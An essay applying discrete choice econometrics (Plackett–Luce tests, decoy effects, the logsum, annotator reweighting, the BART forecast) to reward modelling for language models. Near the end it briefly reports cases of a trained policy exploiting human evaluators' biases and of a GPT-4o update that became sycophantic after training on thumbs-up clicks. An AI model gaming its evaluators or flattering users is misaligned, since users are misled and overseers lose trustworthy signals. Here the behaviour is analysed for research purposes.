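Hausman and Paul Ruud developed a test for rankings in 1987. Under Plackett–Luce, first choices and later choices should give the same coefficients, apart from sampling error. Suppose people in the joke example rank two answers with jokes and a plain one. Their first choices give the jokes a reward of −0.28. But among people who put a joke answer first, 72% prefer the other joke answer to the plain one, which gives a reward of +0.94. The test can also reject Plackett–Luce because people rank their lower choices carelessly, so Hausman and Ruud let the scale vary by rank. A lower scale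 shrinks coefficients towards zero without changing their sign, so it could not explain the change of sign here.

*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised language models, fits one logit to participants' top choices and another to their full rankings. Publishing both is an easy precaution that other studies of rankings could copy.

For annotation, I would rather run an experiment than rely on any of these tests. A developer can randomly assign some annotators to see A and B, and others to see A, B and C, and then compare A's share among those who chose A or B. In the joke example, that share falls from 51.7% to 43.0% when C is a second answer with jokes. About 320 annotators in each group would be enough to detect the change at two standard errors. The comparison doesn't require a particular choice model, but it doesn't show whether similarity or taste caused the change.

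### When an added response helps an existing one

Nested logit, probit and mixed logit share a restriction called regularity, which means that adding an option can never increase the probability of choosing an existing one. Anyone who picks A from A, B and C gets more utility from A than from B, and so would also pick A if C were missing. Regularity therefore holds for every distribution of tastes and every correlation between random terms.

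Marketing researchers have found choices that break this rule. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes two classic context effects. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, increases preference for A. In the compromise effect, the added option makes A look like a middle course between two extremes. For example, if A is a thorough answer and B is a brief one, adding an answer that is as long as A but less accurate could make A more attractive. Adding an exhaustive answer instead could make A look moderate.

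Suppose annotators choose A and B half the time each, and adding a decoy changes the shares to 55% for A, 42% for B and 3% for the decoy. No random utility model allows an added option to raise A's share, so no mixing distribution can make one fit. If the shares were 48%, 40% and 12% instead, the odds of A over B would still have risen, violating Luce's condition, but a nested logit could fit. A developer should check whether A's share has risen before giving up on random utility.

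An effect like this isn't always a bias. Sen argued that people can learn about their situation from the options available to them. An annotator who doesn't know who South Africa's president is might choose the answer "Jacob Zuma" because it is short. If a third response includes the date Zuma left office, the same annotator might instead choose the answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa. Extra responses may improve judgements of fact while distorting judgements of tone.

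A model can represent context effects by letting a response's utility depend on the whole set of available responses. The response then no longer has a single reward, and the developer has to decide which set to use when training the policy. Having annotators score each response separately would avoid this problem but might reduce accuracy. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each option, adding options had almost no effect on the scores, but the highest-scoring option was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's answer when given the full list.

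Language models that act as judges are also sensitive to the other responses. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) had two Llama 3 models compare responses A and B alongside a third response, then replaced the third response. The preference between A and B reversed in 7% of cases for the larger model and 11% for the smaller one, or 14% and 17% when the third response came first in the list. These reversals violate the idea behind IIA, but they don't show whether the third response raised the probability of choosing A or B. Rajput and colleagues tested for an attraction effect in Jev and found the opposite. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer lowered that answer's probability. This was not quite the classic test, because the added labels were similar to an existing option but not clearly worse.

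Human annotators could well be susceptible to decoys. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences, which suggests that some of those preferences were weak enough for a decoy to influence. But that experiment did not add responses. The randomised comparison of two and three responses would test for attraction directly if the third were a decoy.

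## Valuing a set of responses with the logsum

A fitted choice model can also estimate how much a set of options is worth to the people choosing from it. Under logit, this value is the logsum, the log of the summed exponentials of the options' utilities. Transport economists use it to value new railways. A developer could use it to decide whether to show users several drafts, or whether to train separate policies for different groups. However, the logsum counts the random terms in people's utilities as part of the benefit, which is not always justified.

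### The expected utility of the best option

Someone who picks the best of several options gets utility $M = \max_i (V_i + \varepsilon_i)$. This is below $z$ only if every option's utility is below $z$. With independent Gumbel terms, the probability of that is

$$\Pr(M < z) = \prod_i \exp\!\left(-e^{-(z - V_i)}\right) = \exp\!\left(-e^{-(z - L)}\right), \qquad L = \log \sum_i e^{V_i}.$$

So $M$ also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted by the logsum $L$. Because a standard Gumbel variable has a mean of about 0.577, the expected utility of the best option is about $L + 0.577$. The constant is the same for every set, so only $L$ matters when comparing sets.

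The choice probabilities show where the value comes from. Since $P_i = e^{V_i}/e^{L}$, it follows that $L = V_i - \log P_i$ for every option. Averaging over the options a person might choose gives

$$L = \sum_i P_i V_i \;-\; \sum_i P_i \log P_i.$$

The first part is the average systematic utility of the chosen option. The second is the entropy of the choice, which equals the average amount by which the chosen option's random term exceeds 0.577. If two options have the same systematic utility $V$, the logsum is $V + \log 2$. The extra $\log 2$, about 0.69, comes entirely from being able to pick the option with the higher random term.

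### Consumer surplus

Dividing the change in the logsum by the marginal utility of income, $\lambda$, expresses it in money. This is the change in expected consumer surplus:

$$\Delta \mathrm{CS} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\log \sum_i e^{V_i^{\text{after}}} - \log \sum_i e^{V_i^{\text{before}}}\right].$$

The formula assumes that $\lambda$ stays constant, which is reasonable when the change is small relative to a person's income.

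The earlier traveller's utility falls by 0.04 per minute and 0.20 per dollar. A bus takes 30 minutes and costs $2, so its systematic utility is −1.6. A new train takes 20 minutes and costs $4, which also gives −1.6. Adding the train raises the logsum by 0.69, and dividing by 0.20 gives a benefit of $3.47 per trip, even though the train is no better than the bus on time and cost together. Economists justify this benefit on the grounds that the train suits the traveller better on some days, for reasons the model does not include.

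Many papers credit the formula to Williams (1977), although others had used it as early as 1969. Williams's *On the Formation of Travel Demand Models and Economic Evaluation Measures* used random utility theory to make models of travel demand consistent with measures of user benefit. *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models* (Rosen and Small, 1981) addressed the wider question of how to evaluate government programmes when consumers choose among a few distinct options.

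de Jong, Daly and colleagues (2005), in *The logsum as an evaluation measure*, applied the logsum to a proposed high-speed railway linking Amsterdam, The Hague, Rotterdam and Utrecht. They used the Dutch national transport model to predict travel in 2020 with and without the project. The number of train tours on an average working day rose by only about 1%, from 861,487 to 870,569, so most of the benefit went to people who would have taken the train anyway.

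The usual method multiplies the time each passenger saves by a value of time, and counts half that benefit for each new passenger. For commuters, the average time on the train fell from 62.26 to 61.62 minutes. The table compares this method with the logsum.

| Method | Benefit to travellers in 2020 (€ million, 2003 prices) |
|---|---|
| Time saved on the train | 24 |
| Time saved on the train and on the way to and from stations | 58 |
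| Logsum, converted to minutes and then to money using survey values of time | 44–51 |
| Logsum, converted using the transport model's own cost coefficients | 56 |

The researchers call the similarity between the two methods a coincidence. The logsum also covers waiting time, and the transport model's values of time differ from the survey's. The logsum's main advantage is that it can value a new option, such as a railway where there was none, whereas the usual method needs a travel time from before the change.

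Converting the logsum to money was awkward because the transport model used the logarithm of cost, which made the value of an extra euro depend on the fare. Some travellers, such as car passengers, paid nothing, so the researchers had to assign them a cost of one guilder (about €0.45) to avoid dividing by zero.

### The value of a trained policy

Policy training has a similar formula. The best policy, $\pi^*$, brings the KL-regularised objective to its highest value, which for a given prompt is

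$$V^*(x) = \tau \log Z(x) = \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(x,y)/\tau}\right].$$

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses this relationship to rewrite the optimal policy. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) notes that a developer can estimate $V^*$ by averaging over several responses from the starting model.

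If $\tau = 1$ and the starting model is equally likely to write each of $N$ responses, $V^*$ is the logsum minus $\log N$. But the two quantities measure different things, because a traveller sees their own random terms before choosing, while the policy's draw doesn't depend on the user's random terms. The rare occasions when the policy writes the less popular response therefore don't coincide with the occasions when the user would prefer it.

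Suppose responses A and B have rewards of 4 and 0, with $\tau = 1$ and a starting model that writes each half the time. A person whose choices follow a logit model picks A 98.2% of the time, and the trained policy also writes A 98.2% of the time.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Logsum for a person who chooses | 3.93 + 0.09 | 4.02 |
| Average utility of the policy's responses | 0.982 × 4 | 3.93 |
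| Highest value of the training objective, $V^*$ | 3.93 − 0.60 | 3.33 |

The logsum adds 0.09 for the random terms, while $V^*$ subtracts 0.60 as a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Users don't experience that penalty directly. A developer who wants to know how well a policy serves its users should therefore measure the average utility of its responses, not the logsum or $V^*$.

### Two types of user and two responses

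The distinction between taste and noise matters more when people differ. Suppose half of users value response A at 4 and response B at 0, and the other half value A at 0 and B at 4.

| Calculation | Value | Gain over one response | Gain from matching tastes | Gain from random terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same response | 2 | | | |
| Logsum of average utilities | 2.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
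| Average of each type's own logsum | 4.02 | 2.02 | 1.93 | 0.09 |

Averaging the utilities first gives both responses a utility of 2, which describes an imaginary user with no preference between them, so the whole gain of 0.69 comes from the random terms. A pooled reward model has the same problem. A and B win equally often in the pooled comparisons, so the model gives them equal rewards, and the gain calculated from those rewards is only about a third of the true gain from offering both.

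Calculating each type's logsum before averaging gives a gain of 2.02, about 96% of which comes from matching tastes. The logsum is convex in the utilities, so averaging the utilities first never gives a higher result than averaging the logsums and usually gives a lower one.

The random terms account for a larger share of the gain when preferences are weaker. If the two types had utilities of (1, 0) and (0, 1), offering both responses would raise the value from 0.5 to 1.31. Matching tastes would contribute 0.23 of that 0.81 gain, and the random terms would contribute 0.58. Developers who use the logsum should report the two parts separately, because only the first is a benefit if the random terms are errors.

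### Menus, drafts and personalisation

The logsum is most appropriate when users choose for themselves from a menu. The best menu may not include the best single response. Suppose there is also a response C that both types value at 2.5. It has the highest average utility, so a developer who can offer only one response should offer C. If the developer can offer two, A and B together have an average logsum of 4.02, compared with 3.39 for A and C. The logsum of average utilities would wrongly favour a menu that includes C.

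Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, found a real example in a survey where people ranked types of sushi. They looked for the menu with the highest expected utility for a person who picks their favourite item from it. Under logit, this expected utility is the logsum, and the best menu of two was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. Under a probit model that allowed correlated utilities, fitted to best-of-three choices, sea urchin replaced the fatty tuna. Sea urchin divides people, but it appeals to many who don't want tuna. With this change, more people in the test data had their favourite on the menu. As the researchers acknowledge, that count doesn't measure how much anyone gained, since some people may like their second choice almost as much as their first.

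Several drafts of one answer also make a menu. If the drafts are equally good and users' random reactions to them are real and independent, $n$ drafts are worth $\log n$ more than one. The second adds 0.69, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. A user who loses 0.35 by reading each extra draft would be best off with three. If a reward model picks the draft for the user, this gain disappears, because the model predicts only the systematic part of the user's utility.

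Gans (2026) makes a related argument in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. Training a model towards one fixed weighting of objectives makes it less flexible, which is a drawback if the objectives are uncertain or differ between users. It can then be better to leave the decision to the user. But this can be worse when people find it hard to use the extra information, much as users may not want to read four drafts.

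The logsum also helps compare a shared model with personalised ones. In the example with two types, a developer who knows each user's type can give everyone their favourite response, which raises average utility from 2 with one shared response to 4. A menu of both responses does about as well as personalisation, with an average utility of 4.02 if the random terms are real preferences and 3.93 if they are errors. Comparing the training objectives would understate the benefit of personalisation. With the same starting model as before, $V^*$ rises from 2 for a shared policy to 3.33 for separate ones, while average utility rises from 2 to 3.93.

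The value of personalisation depends on how much tastes differ. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) compares personal recommendations with one public ranking, using a parameter for how much of an item's utility depends on personal fit. When that parameter is small, the extra value of personalisation grows with its square, so halving the parameter cuts the extra value to about a quarter.

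Competition between AI providers can add to the benefit. According to *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), a provider with one public policy may withhold information from everyone to avoid outcomes it dislikes for some users. When providers can instead commit to a separate policy for each user, competition pushes each user's outcome close to the best that the providers' common information allows.

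No alignment work from 2025 or 2026 appears to use the logsum to measure how much users gain from a language model's responses. The sushi experiment is the closest, because its researchers present their method as reward modelling, but they did not test it on text. Aouad and colleagues add up users' utilities, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses a weighted average of linear utilities to measure the welfare lost through RLHF. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) calculates consumer surplus with a logsum, but for shoppers in simulated markets where language models set the prices. The case for using the logsum in reward learning therefore rests on an untested analogy with transport.

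### When the logsum misleads

If the random terms are mistakes, the logsum can rise while users become worse off. Adding ten drafts worth 0 to one draft worth 4 raises the logsum from 4 to 4.17. But users who choose by a logit will then pick a worthless draft 15% of the time, and their average utility will fall from 4 to 3.38.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, avoid this problem by leaving the random terms out of welfare. They model AI agents that choose among recommendations from competing platforms. The agents choose according to a logit model, but a user's welfare depends only on the true value of the chosen item. The researchers subtract the value lost when a random choice selects a worse item.

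Their model also shows why users need to be able to judge the options before choosing. In one example, a user's original platform always offers items worth 0.5. The user's agent then gains access to 19 more platforms, one with items worth 1 and 18 with worthless items. Every platform describes its items as perfect, and the agent learns an item's value only after the user has consumed it. Over the first ten rounds, the user's average welfare is at most 0.15, compared with 0.5 from the original platform alone. Users who can't tell a correct legal answer from an incorrect one would face a similar problem with a menu of drafts.

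Duplicates inflate the logsum even when users make no mistakes. Adding an exact copy of every response raises the logsum by $\log 2$, or 0.69, although users have no new choices. In the transport example, painting half the buses blue would appear to be worth $3.47 per trip. A nested logit reduces this error. If two equally good responses are the only ones in a nest with parameter $\lambda_{\text{nest}}$, the second adds only $\lambda_{\text{nest}} \log 2$, which approaches zero as their random terms become identical. $V^*$ doesn't have this problem if each response and its copy split the original's probability under the starting model, because $V^*$ averages over responses instead of adding them up.

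Differences in scale make it hard to compare gains between people. For someone with scale $\mu$, the logsum in units of their own utility is

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\log \sum_i e^{\mu V_i}.$$

When two responses have the same systematic utility, offering both is worth $(\log 2)/\mu$ more than offering one. This is 0.35 for a careful person with scale 2 and 1.39 for a careless one with scale 0.5. If carelessness only means more errors, neither person benefits from having a choice, even though the careless one seems to benefit four times as much. Fitting a separate logit to each person with the scale set to 1 would give both a gain of 0.69, but in different units.

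When a mixed logit allows the cost coefficient to vary between people, the analyst must convert each person's logsum to money before averaging, as de Jong and colleagues explain. But Daly, Hess and Train (2012), in *Assuring finite moments for willingness to pay in random coefficients models*, warn that willingness to pay may not have a finite mean. Willingness to pay has the cost coefficient in its denominator, so whether its mean is finite depends on that coefficient's distribution.

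In the transport example, suppose the cost coefficient is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.40 instead of being 0.20 for everyone. The median benefit of the new train is still $3.47 per trip, but the mean depends on people who hardly care about money. The mean is $7.54 if the analyst excludes coefficients below 0.01 and $17.84 if the cut-off is 0.0001, and it grows without limit as the cut-off approaches zero. A simulation with a finite number of draws returns a finite average, so the analyst may not notice that the true mean is infinite.

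If the cost coefficient is lognormal, its inverse has a finite mean, although a few people may still dominate the average. The analyst can also keep the coefficient above a sensible minimum, or specify the distribution of money values directly. Dividing the average logsum by the average cost coefficient also gives a finite result, but gives less weight to the dollar benefits of people who care less about money. A developer who measured the value of responses in waiting time would have the same difficulty, since some annotators hardly mind waiting.

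## Checking the fitted reward on new people and new responses

The usual check on a fitted reward is to hold out some comparisons from training and count how often the model scores the preferred response higher. This measures how well the model predicts choices, but not whether it measures the developer's target. In the joke example, the two jokes have an average utility of −0.5 but win 51.7% of comparisons. A reward that wrongly scores the jokes above the plain answer therefore predicts about 51.7% of held-out choices correctly, while one that correctly scores them below it predicts about 48.3%. The cross-entropy loss is also lower for the wrong reward, at 0.693 for the pooled estimate of +0.07 compared with 0.733 for the true average.

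Two sets of rewards can have identical accuracy but differ on which response has the higher average utility. Suppose one annotator's fitted reward favours A by 2 and another's favours B by 1, so the average favours A. Halving the first and doubling the second doesn't change which response each annotator is predicted to prefer, but the average now favours B. *PEBS* proves more generally that multiplying each annotator's rewards by a positive number and adding a constant leaves pair accuracy unchanged. In its tests on PRISM, adjusting the rewards to each annotator's rating scale cut the error in predicted ratings by 8.6%, while pair accuracy stayed at 68.3%.

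A reward model's accuracy is also a weak predictor of how well the trained policy performs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two, and reward models with similar accuracy led to different policies. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained language models with 13 different reward models and found that accuracy measures better predicted which reward model would produce the best policy when they accounted for how harmful each error was.

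Agreement between annotators is another common check. Coyne points out that it suits questions of fact or company policy, but not the preferences of a population, where disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure.

More informative checks change something about the data and see whether the reward still holds:

| What the developer changes | Sign of failure | Assumption in doubt |
|---|---|---|
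| Annotators | predictions get worse for new people | the training annotators resemble the people the model will serve |
| Kinds of response | predictions get worse for unfamiliar responses | the features capture what people value |
| Mix of pairs | the ranking of a fixed set of responses changes | one reward function fits everyone |
| Group examined | rewards are too large, too small or reversed for some groups | groups share tastes and scale |
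| Policy that writes the responses | its responses win less often than their rewards predict | the reward holds outside the training data |

### New annotators

A random split of comparisons usually puts the same people in the training and test sets, so a model can score well by learning their habits. *PEBS* instead trained a pooled reward model on 1,113 PRISM participants and tested it on 278 others, with 64.0% accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without knowing the best achievable accuracy. In the joke example, no shared reward can exceed 51.7%, but a model given each person's tastes can reach 81%.

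Two studies of personalised rewards used almost the same design on PRISM and got very different results. *LoRe* (2025) and *One Adapts to Any* each dropped users with fewer than six dialogues, divided the remaining 1,286 or 1,287 into equal groups of familiar and new users, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. The personalised methods estimated each new user's tastes from a few of that user's choices. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

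| Method | *LoRe*: familiar users | *LoRe*: new users | *One Adapts to Any*: familiar users | *One Adapts to Any*: new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 64.0 | 61.0 | 64.3 | 64.2 |
| Variational preference learning | 64.6 | 58.2 | 64.6 | 64.0 |
| PAL (mixture of typical users) | 70.8 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 61.4 |
| LoRe (low-rank rewards) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Meta reward modeling | not tested | not tested | 65.3 | 65.2 |

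In the first study, PAL's 12-point drop is a clear failure to generalise to new people. In the second, PAL has almost no drop, and LoRe does worse than the pooled model, which it beat by 10 points in the first study. Chance doesn't explain the difference, because the standard deviations across splits are about one point. Each study's results favour its own method, but the smaller gains are more plausible because *LoRe* reports an average of fewer than four example choices per new user. Until the two sets of results are reconciled, PRISM provides little evidence that personalisation improves predictions for new people by more than a point or so.

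*One Adapts to Any* also reports that most methods did worse than guessing on the hardest users. Part of this must be a selection effect. If every user had four test pairs and a true accuracy of 64%, the worst-scoring tenth would average only 21% by chance. A fairer test would use half of each user's test pairs to identify the hardest users and the other half to measure their accuracy.

Some studies also make the test pairs harder. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) tested on 378 new PRISM users but kept only pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses pairs of equal general quality that differ only in how well they meet one user's needs, and current reward models perform poorly on them. Both kinds of pairs are good for studying differences in taste, but accuracy on them isn't comparable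 with accuracy on unfiltered data.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested whether reward models can detect strong preferences in new people. They trained the same reward model on 25 subsets each of PRISM and Community Alignment, leaving each user out of five of the subsets. The model predicted strong preferences better than weak ones for pairs in its training data, but for new annotators, strength made little difference except at the extremes. This is a problem for a developer who wants average utility, which depends on how strong preferences are.

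For a model of how tastes vary, we should also check whether a new person's early choices predict their later ones as well as the model implies.

### New responses and the BART forecast

PRISM contains responses from 21 language models. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models had learned to favour particular models' writing, and did much worse on unseen pairs in which a less popular model's response won. The reward models also overvalued length in new pairs and memorised the exceptions. The researchers recommend testing for such shortcuts on response models or groups of users absent from training.

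Besides its training data, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) has three sets: familiar users with new prompts, new users with familiar prompts, and new users with new prompts. Comparing them helps show whether new people or new prompts cause a failure. The original PRISM data can't support this design because its users did not share prompts. Community Alignment can support it better because it has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced that dataset, reports a median of 26 conversations per annotator, compared with 6 in PRISM.

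McFadden's BART forecast was a test of this kind, because nobody in its data had used the new railway. Train's (1977) *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* gives a less favorable account than the famous match between the forecast 6.3% and the actual 6.2%. Train fitted a logit to the choices of 771 workers before BART opened and used it to predict the choices of a second sample after the opening.

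| Share of work trips (%) | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, without BART on foot | Actual, without BART on foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Carpool | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART, walking to the station | 7.5 | 0.6 | | |
| BART, reaching the station by car or bus | 4.8 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| All BART | 12.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

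The model predicted nearly twice as many BART trips as people made. Its worst error was for passengers who walked to the station, whose share it overpredicted by a factor of twelve. Train then removed that option, along with the four people who had chosen it, and the remaining BART shares matched closely. McFadden's table in ACCESS (2002) has the same figures as this second comparison, so the 6.3% figure depends on leaving out the worst prediction after seeing the results. The match was also partly luck, because the actual share came from only about 39 BART users and has a standard error of about one percentage point.

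Train's search for the cause of the overprediction is a useful example for diagnosing a reward. Similarity between the kinds of public transport did not explain all of the error, since two models without IIA still overpredicted public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the logit. A model fitted after BART opened showed that walking to BART had some unmeasured drawback that walking to a bus did not. The data were also faulty, because planners' files for 1975 still contained walking times from a denser bus network planned for 1980, which made buses look too convenient.

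The forecast of how many people would walk to BART failed because the model treated walking to BART like walking to a bus. A reward model does something similar when it scores a new kind of response by its resemblance to familiar ones. A developer should therefore report errors separately for each kind of response, since large errors can cancel out in the total.

### A different mix of pairs

A developer can change the mix of pairs without new data by giving some comparisons more weight, such as those between long and short responses. The developer then refits the model and checks whether it still ranks a fixed set of responses in the same order. Refitting on random resamples with the original mix shows how much the order changes by chance.

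If everyone shared one reward function and the model were correct, changing the mix would affect only the precision of the estimates. A larger change suggests that people differ or that the features are inadequate. With real opinions in the Pew surveys, moving a fifth of the sampling weight changed the pooled winner. But a stable order doesn't prove that the reward is right. If the data contain only the two-joke answer and the plain one, reweighting the pairs won't show that the pooled model's choice is wrong.

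The responses developers generate also limit what this check can find. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that language models' default responses are too alike to reveal many differences in people's tastes, so its researchers deliberately generated varied ones.

### Groups of annotators

Average results can hide a poor fit for small groups, as Imai and colleagues found for under-represented education groups in PRISM and Community Alignment. To find out why a group fits badly, a developer can fit a small logit to that group's held-out choices:

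$$\Pr(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(a\,\Delta r + b\,\Delta x),$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in fitted reward between A and B, and $\Delta x$ is their difference in some feature, such as length. If the reward suits the group, $a$ is close to 1 and $b$ close to 0. If only $a$ differs, the group is probably more or less consistent than average. If $b$ is clearly different from zero, the group values length differently from the model.

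The cause may still be something other than the group's tastes. In Community Alignment, Verhoeven and colleagues found that predictions were much worse for new annotators with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of those annotators had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so the difference could come from education or from how the wave was run.

Demographic groups may also miss most of the variation among annotators. *PEBS* compared annotators' rating scales with their age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English. Only one relationship remained significant after correcting for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in annotators' baseline scores. Grouping people by their earlier choices, such as how often they picked the shorter response, would probably reveal more.

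### After the policy has been trained

Training can exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the developer needs new comparisons between responses from the trained policy and the starting model. When the trained policy's response scores higher by 1, it should win 73% of the time. If it wins only 55%, the log odds of winning are 0.2 instead of 1, and four fifths of the predicted improvement is missing.

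Existing datasets can't provide this check because, as *LoRe* notes, their annotators are no longer available to judge new responses. Researchers often use AI judges instead, but these are usually trained on pooled preferences, so they tend to favour the majority's tastes.

New human judgements can also mislead. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a case in which RLHF raised performance by 9.4 points as judged by human evaluators, while performance on the true objective fell by 1.8 points, because the policy had learned to exploit the evaluators' biases. Questions with verifiable answers therefore need a separate check against the facts. For matters of taste, the new comparisons should include repeated questions or some measure of how strongly people prefer a response, because a policy that tells unwanted jokes would still win 51.7% of comparisons.

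### Combining stated and observed choices

Transport researchers can also compare what people say they would choose with what they do. Surveys can cover options that don't exist yet and vary their attributes independently, while observed choices have real consequences. Combined estimation uses both, with shared tastes and a relative scale, as in the earlier comparison of two groups:

$$V^{\text{observed}} = c^{\text{observed}} + \beta \cdot x, \qquad V^{\text{stated}} = c^{\text{stated}} + \mu\,\beta \cdot x.$$

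Here $\mu$ is the scale of the stated choices relative to the observed ones. The separate constants $c$ let each option be more or less popular in the survey than in reality.

Hensher and Louviere, in *A Comparison of Elasticities*, scaled survey coefficients to fit the observed choices of commuters in six Australian cities. Multiplying the coefficients by 0.475 gave the best fit, so $\mu$ was about 2. Real trips were harder to predict from time and cost, probably because they depend on many things that a survey leaves out.

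A relative scale can't correct differences in the trade-offs themselves. When the two sets of choices are fitted separately, the survey choices imply that travellers valued an hour on public transport at about $8.20, while the observed choices imply about $1.20, although the second figure is imprecise.

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the consequences are real. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that measured both hypothetical and real payments. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, and some ratios were far higher. The bias can also go the other way. Also in 2005, David Brownstone and Kenneth Small reported that Californian drivers' use of toll lanes implied a value of time at least twice as high as their answers to hypothetical questions did.

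Annotation could have a similar bias, since an annotator who prefers a confident legal answer doesn't have to rely on it in court. A developer who wants to correct for this needs data comparable to observed travel, from choices whose consequences people actually bear.

### Why clicks and continued use are poor substitutes

Thumbs-up clicks and continued use are the obvious candidates, but both are worse evidence of welfare than buying a train ticket. A commuter spends money and time on the train, and knows by the end of the week whether it was slow. Users give up nothing by clicking, and often click before they can tell whether an answer was right.

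The people who click are also unrepresentative. In the joke example, suppose people who like the jokes click thumbs-up after 10% of answers, and people who dislike them click thumbs-down after 1%. Then 96% of clicks are positive, although the average utility is negative. If the 30% who dislike jokes stop using the product, the jokes will win 73% of comparisons among the remaining users. Even one person's continued use is ambiguous, since they may return because the last answer helped, because it failed, or out of habit.

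Feedback from users can reward flattery too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively agreeable. The company said a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had probably contributed to the problem.

Annotators sometimes show the same tendency. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the choices of US annotators in Community Alignment. When a user had made an invalid factual claim, annotators preferred the more agreeable response in 29% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19%. When users had made contested claims about themselves, annotators preferred the more agreeable response in 20% of cases and the less agreeable one in 35%. So annotators don't always reward agreement, but they do in some cases where it does harm.

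Later outcomes would be better evidence. A developer could check whether code still works a month later, or ask users after a few weeks whether they had to correct the advice. Such data would be scarce, but combined estimation could still make use of them. The developer could estimate the trade-offs between features from annotators' choices, then use later outcomes to correct the overall value of each kind of response.

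### Weighting annotators to match users

Econometricians often have samples that don't match the population. Interviewing passengers at a station is a cheap way to find people who take the train, but it gives the sample too many of them. In 1977 Charles Manski and Steven Lerman showed how to correct for this by weighting each person's contribution to the log-likelihood by

$$\frac{\text{share of the population choosing that person's option}}{\text{share of the sample choosing it}}.$$

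If 6% of commuters take the train but they make up half the sample, each train commuter gets a weight of 0.12 and everyone else gets 1.88. A developer would need similar weights for a dataset built mainly from conversations that users had complained about, and to calculate them would have to know what share of all conversations lead to complaints.

Survey weighting applies the same idea to kinds of people. Each annotator's weight is their group's share of users divided by its share of annotators. Suppose people who dislike jokes are 30% of users but only 10% of annotators. The jokes then win 66% of comparisons in the data. Giving the people who dislike jokes a weight of 3 and the others 0.78 restores the correct 51.7%. Weighting also reduces precision, so 1,000 annotators weighted this way give an estimate about as precise as 690 unweighted ones would.

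The pooled reward for the weighted data is still +0.07, because weights correct who is in the sample but not how the pooled model combines their preferences. Estimating each group's utility separately and then weighting the results would give the true average of −0.5.

Weighting also can't correct for tastes that are missing from the data. If nobody who dislikes jokes signs up as an annotator, there are no choices from such people to weight more heavily. The problem is harder to see when they are under-represented within every age group and region. Demographic weights would then make the sample match the users in age and region, but the fitted reward would still overrate jokes. The developer would have to find the missing people, for instance by paying users who recently cancelled their subscriptions to compare responses.
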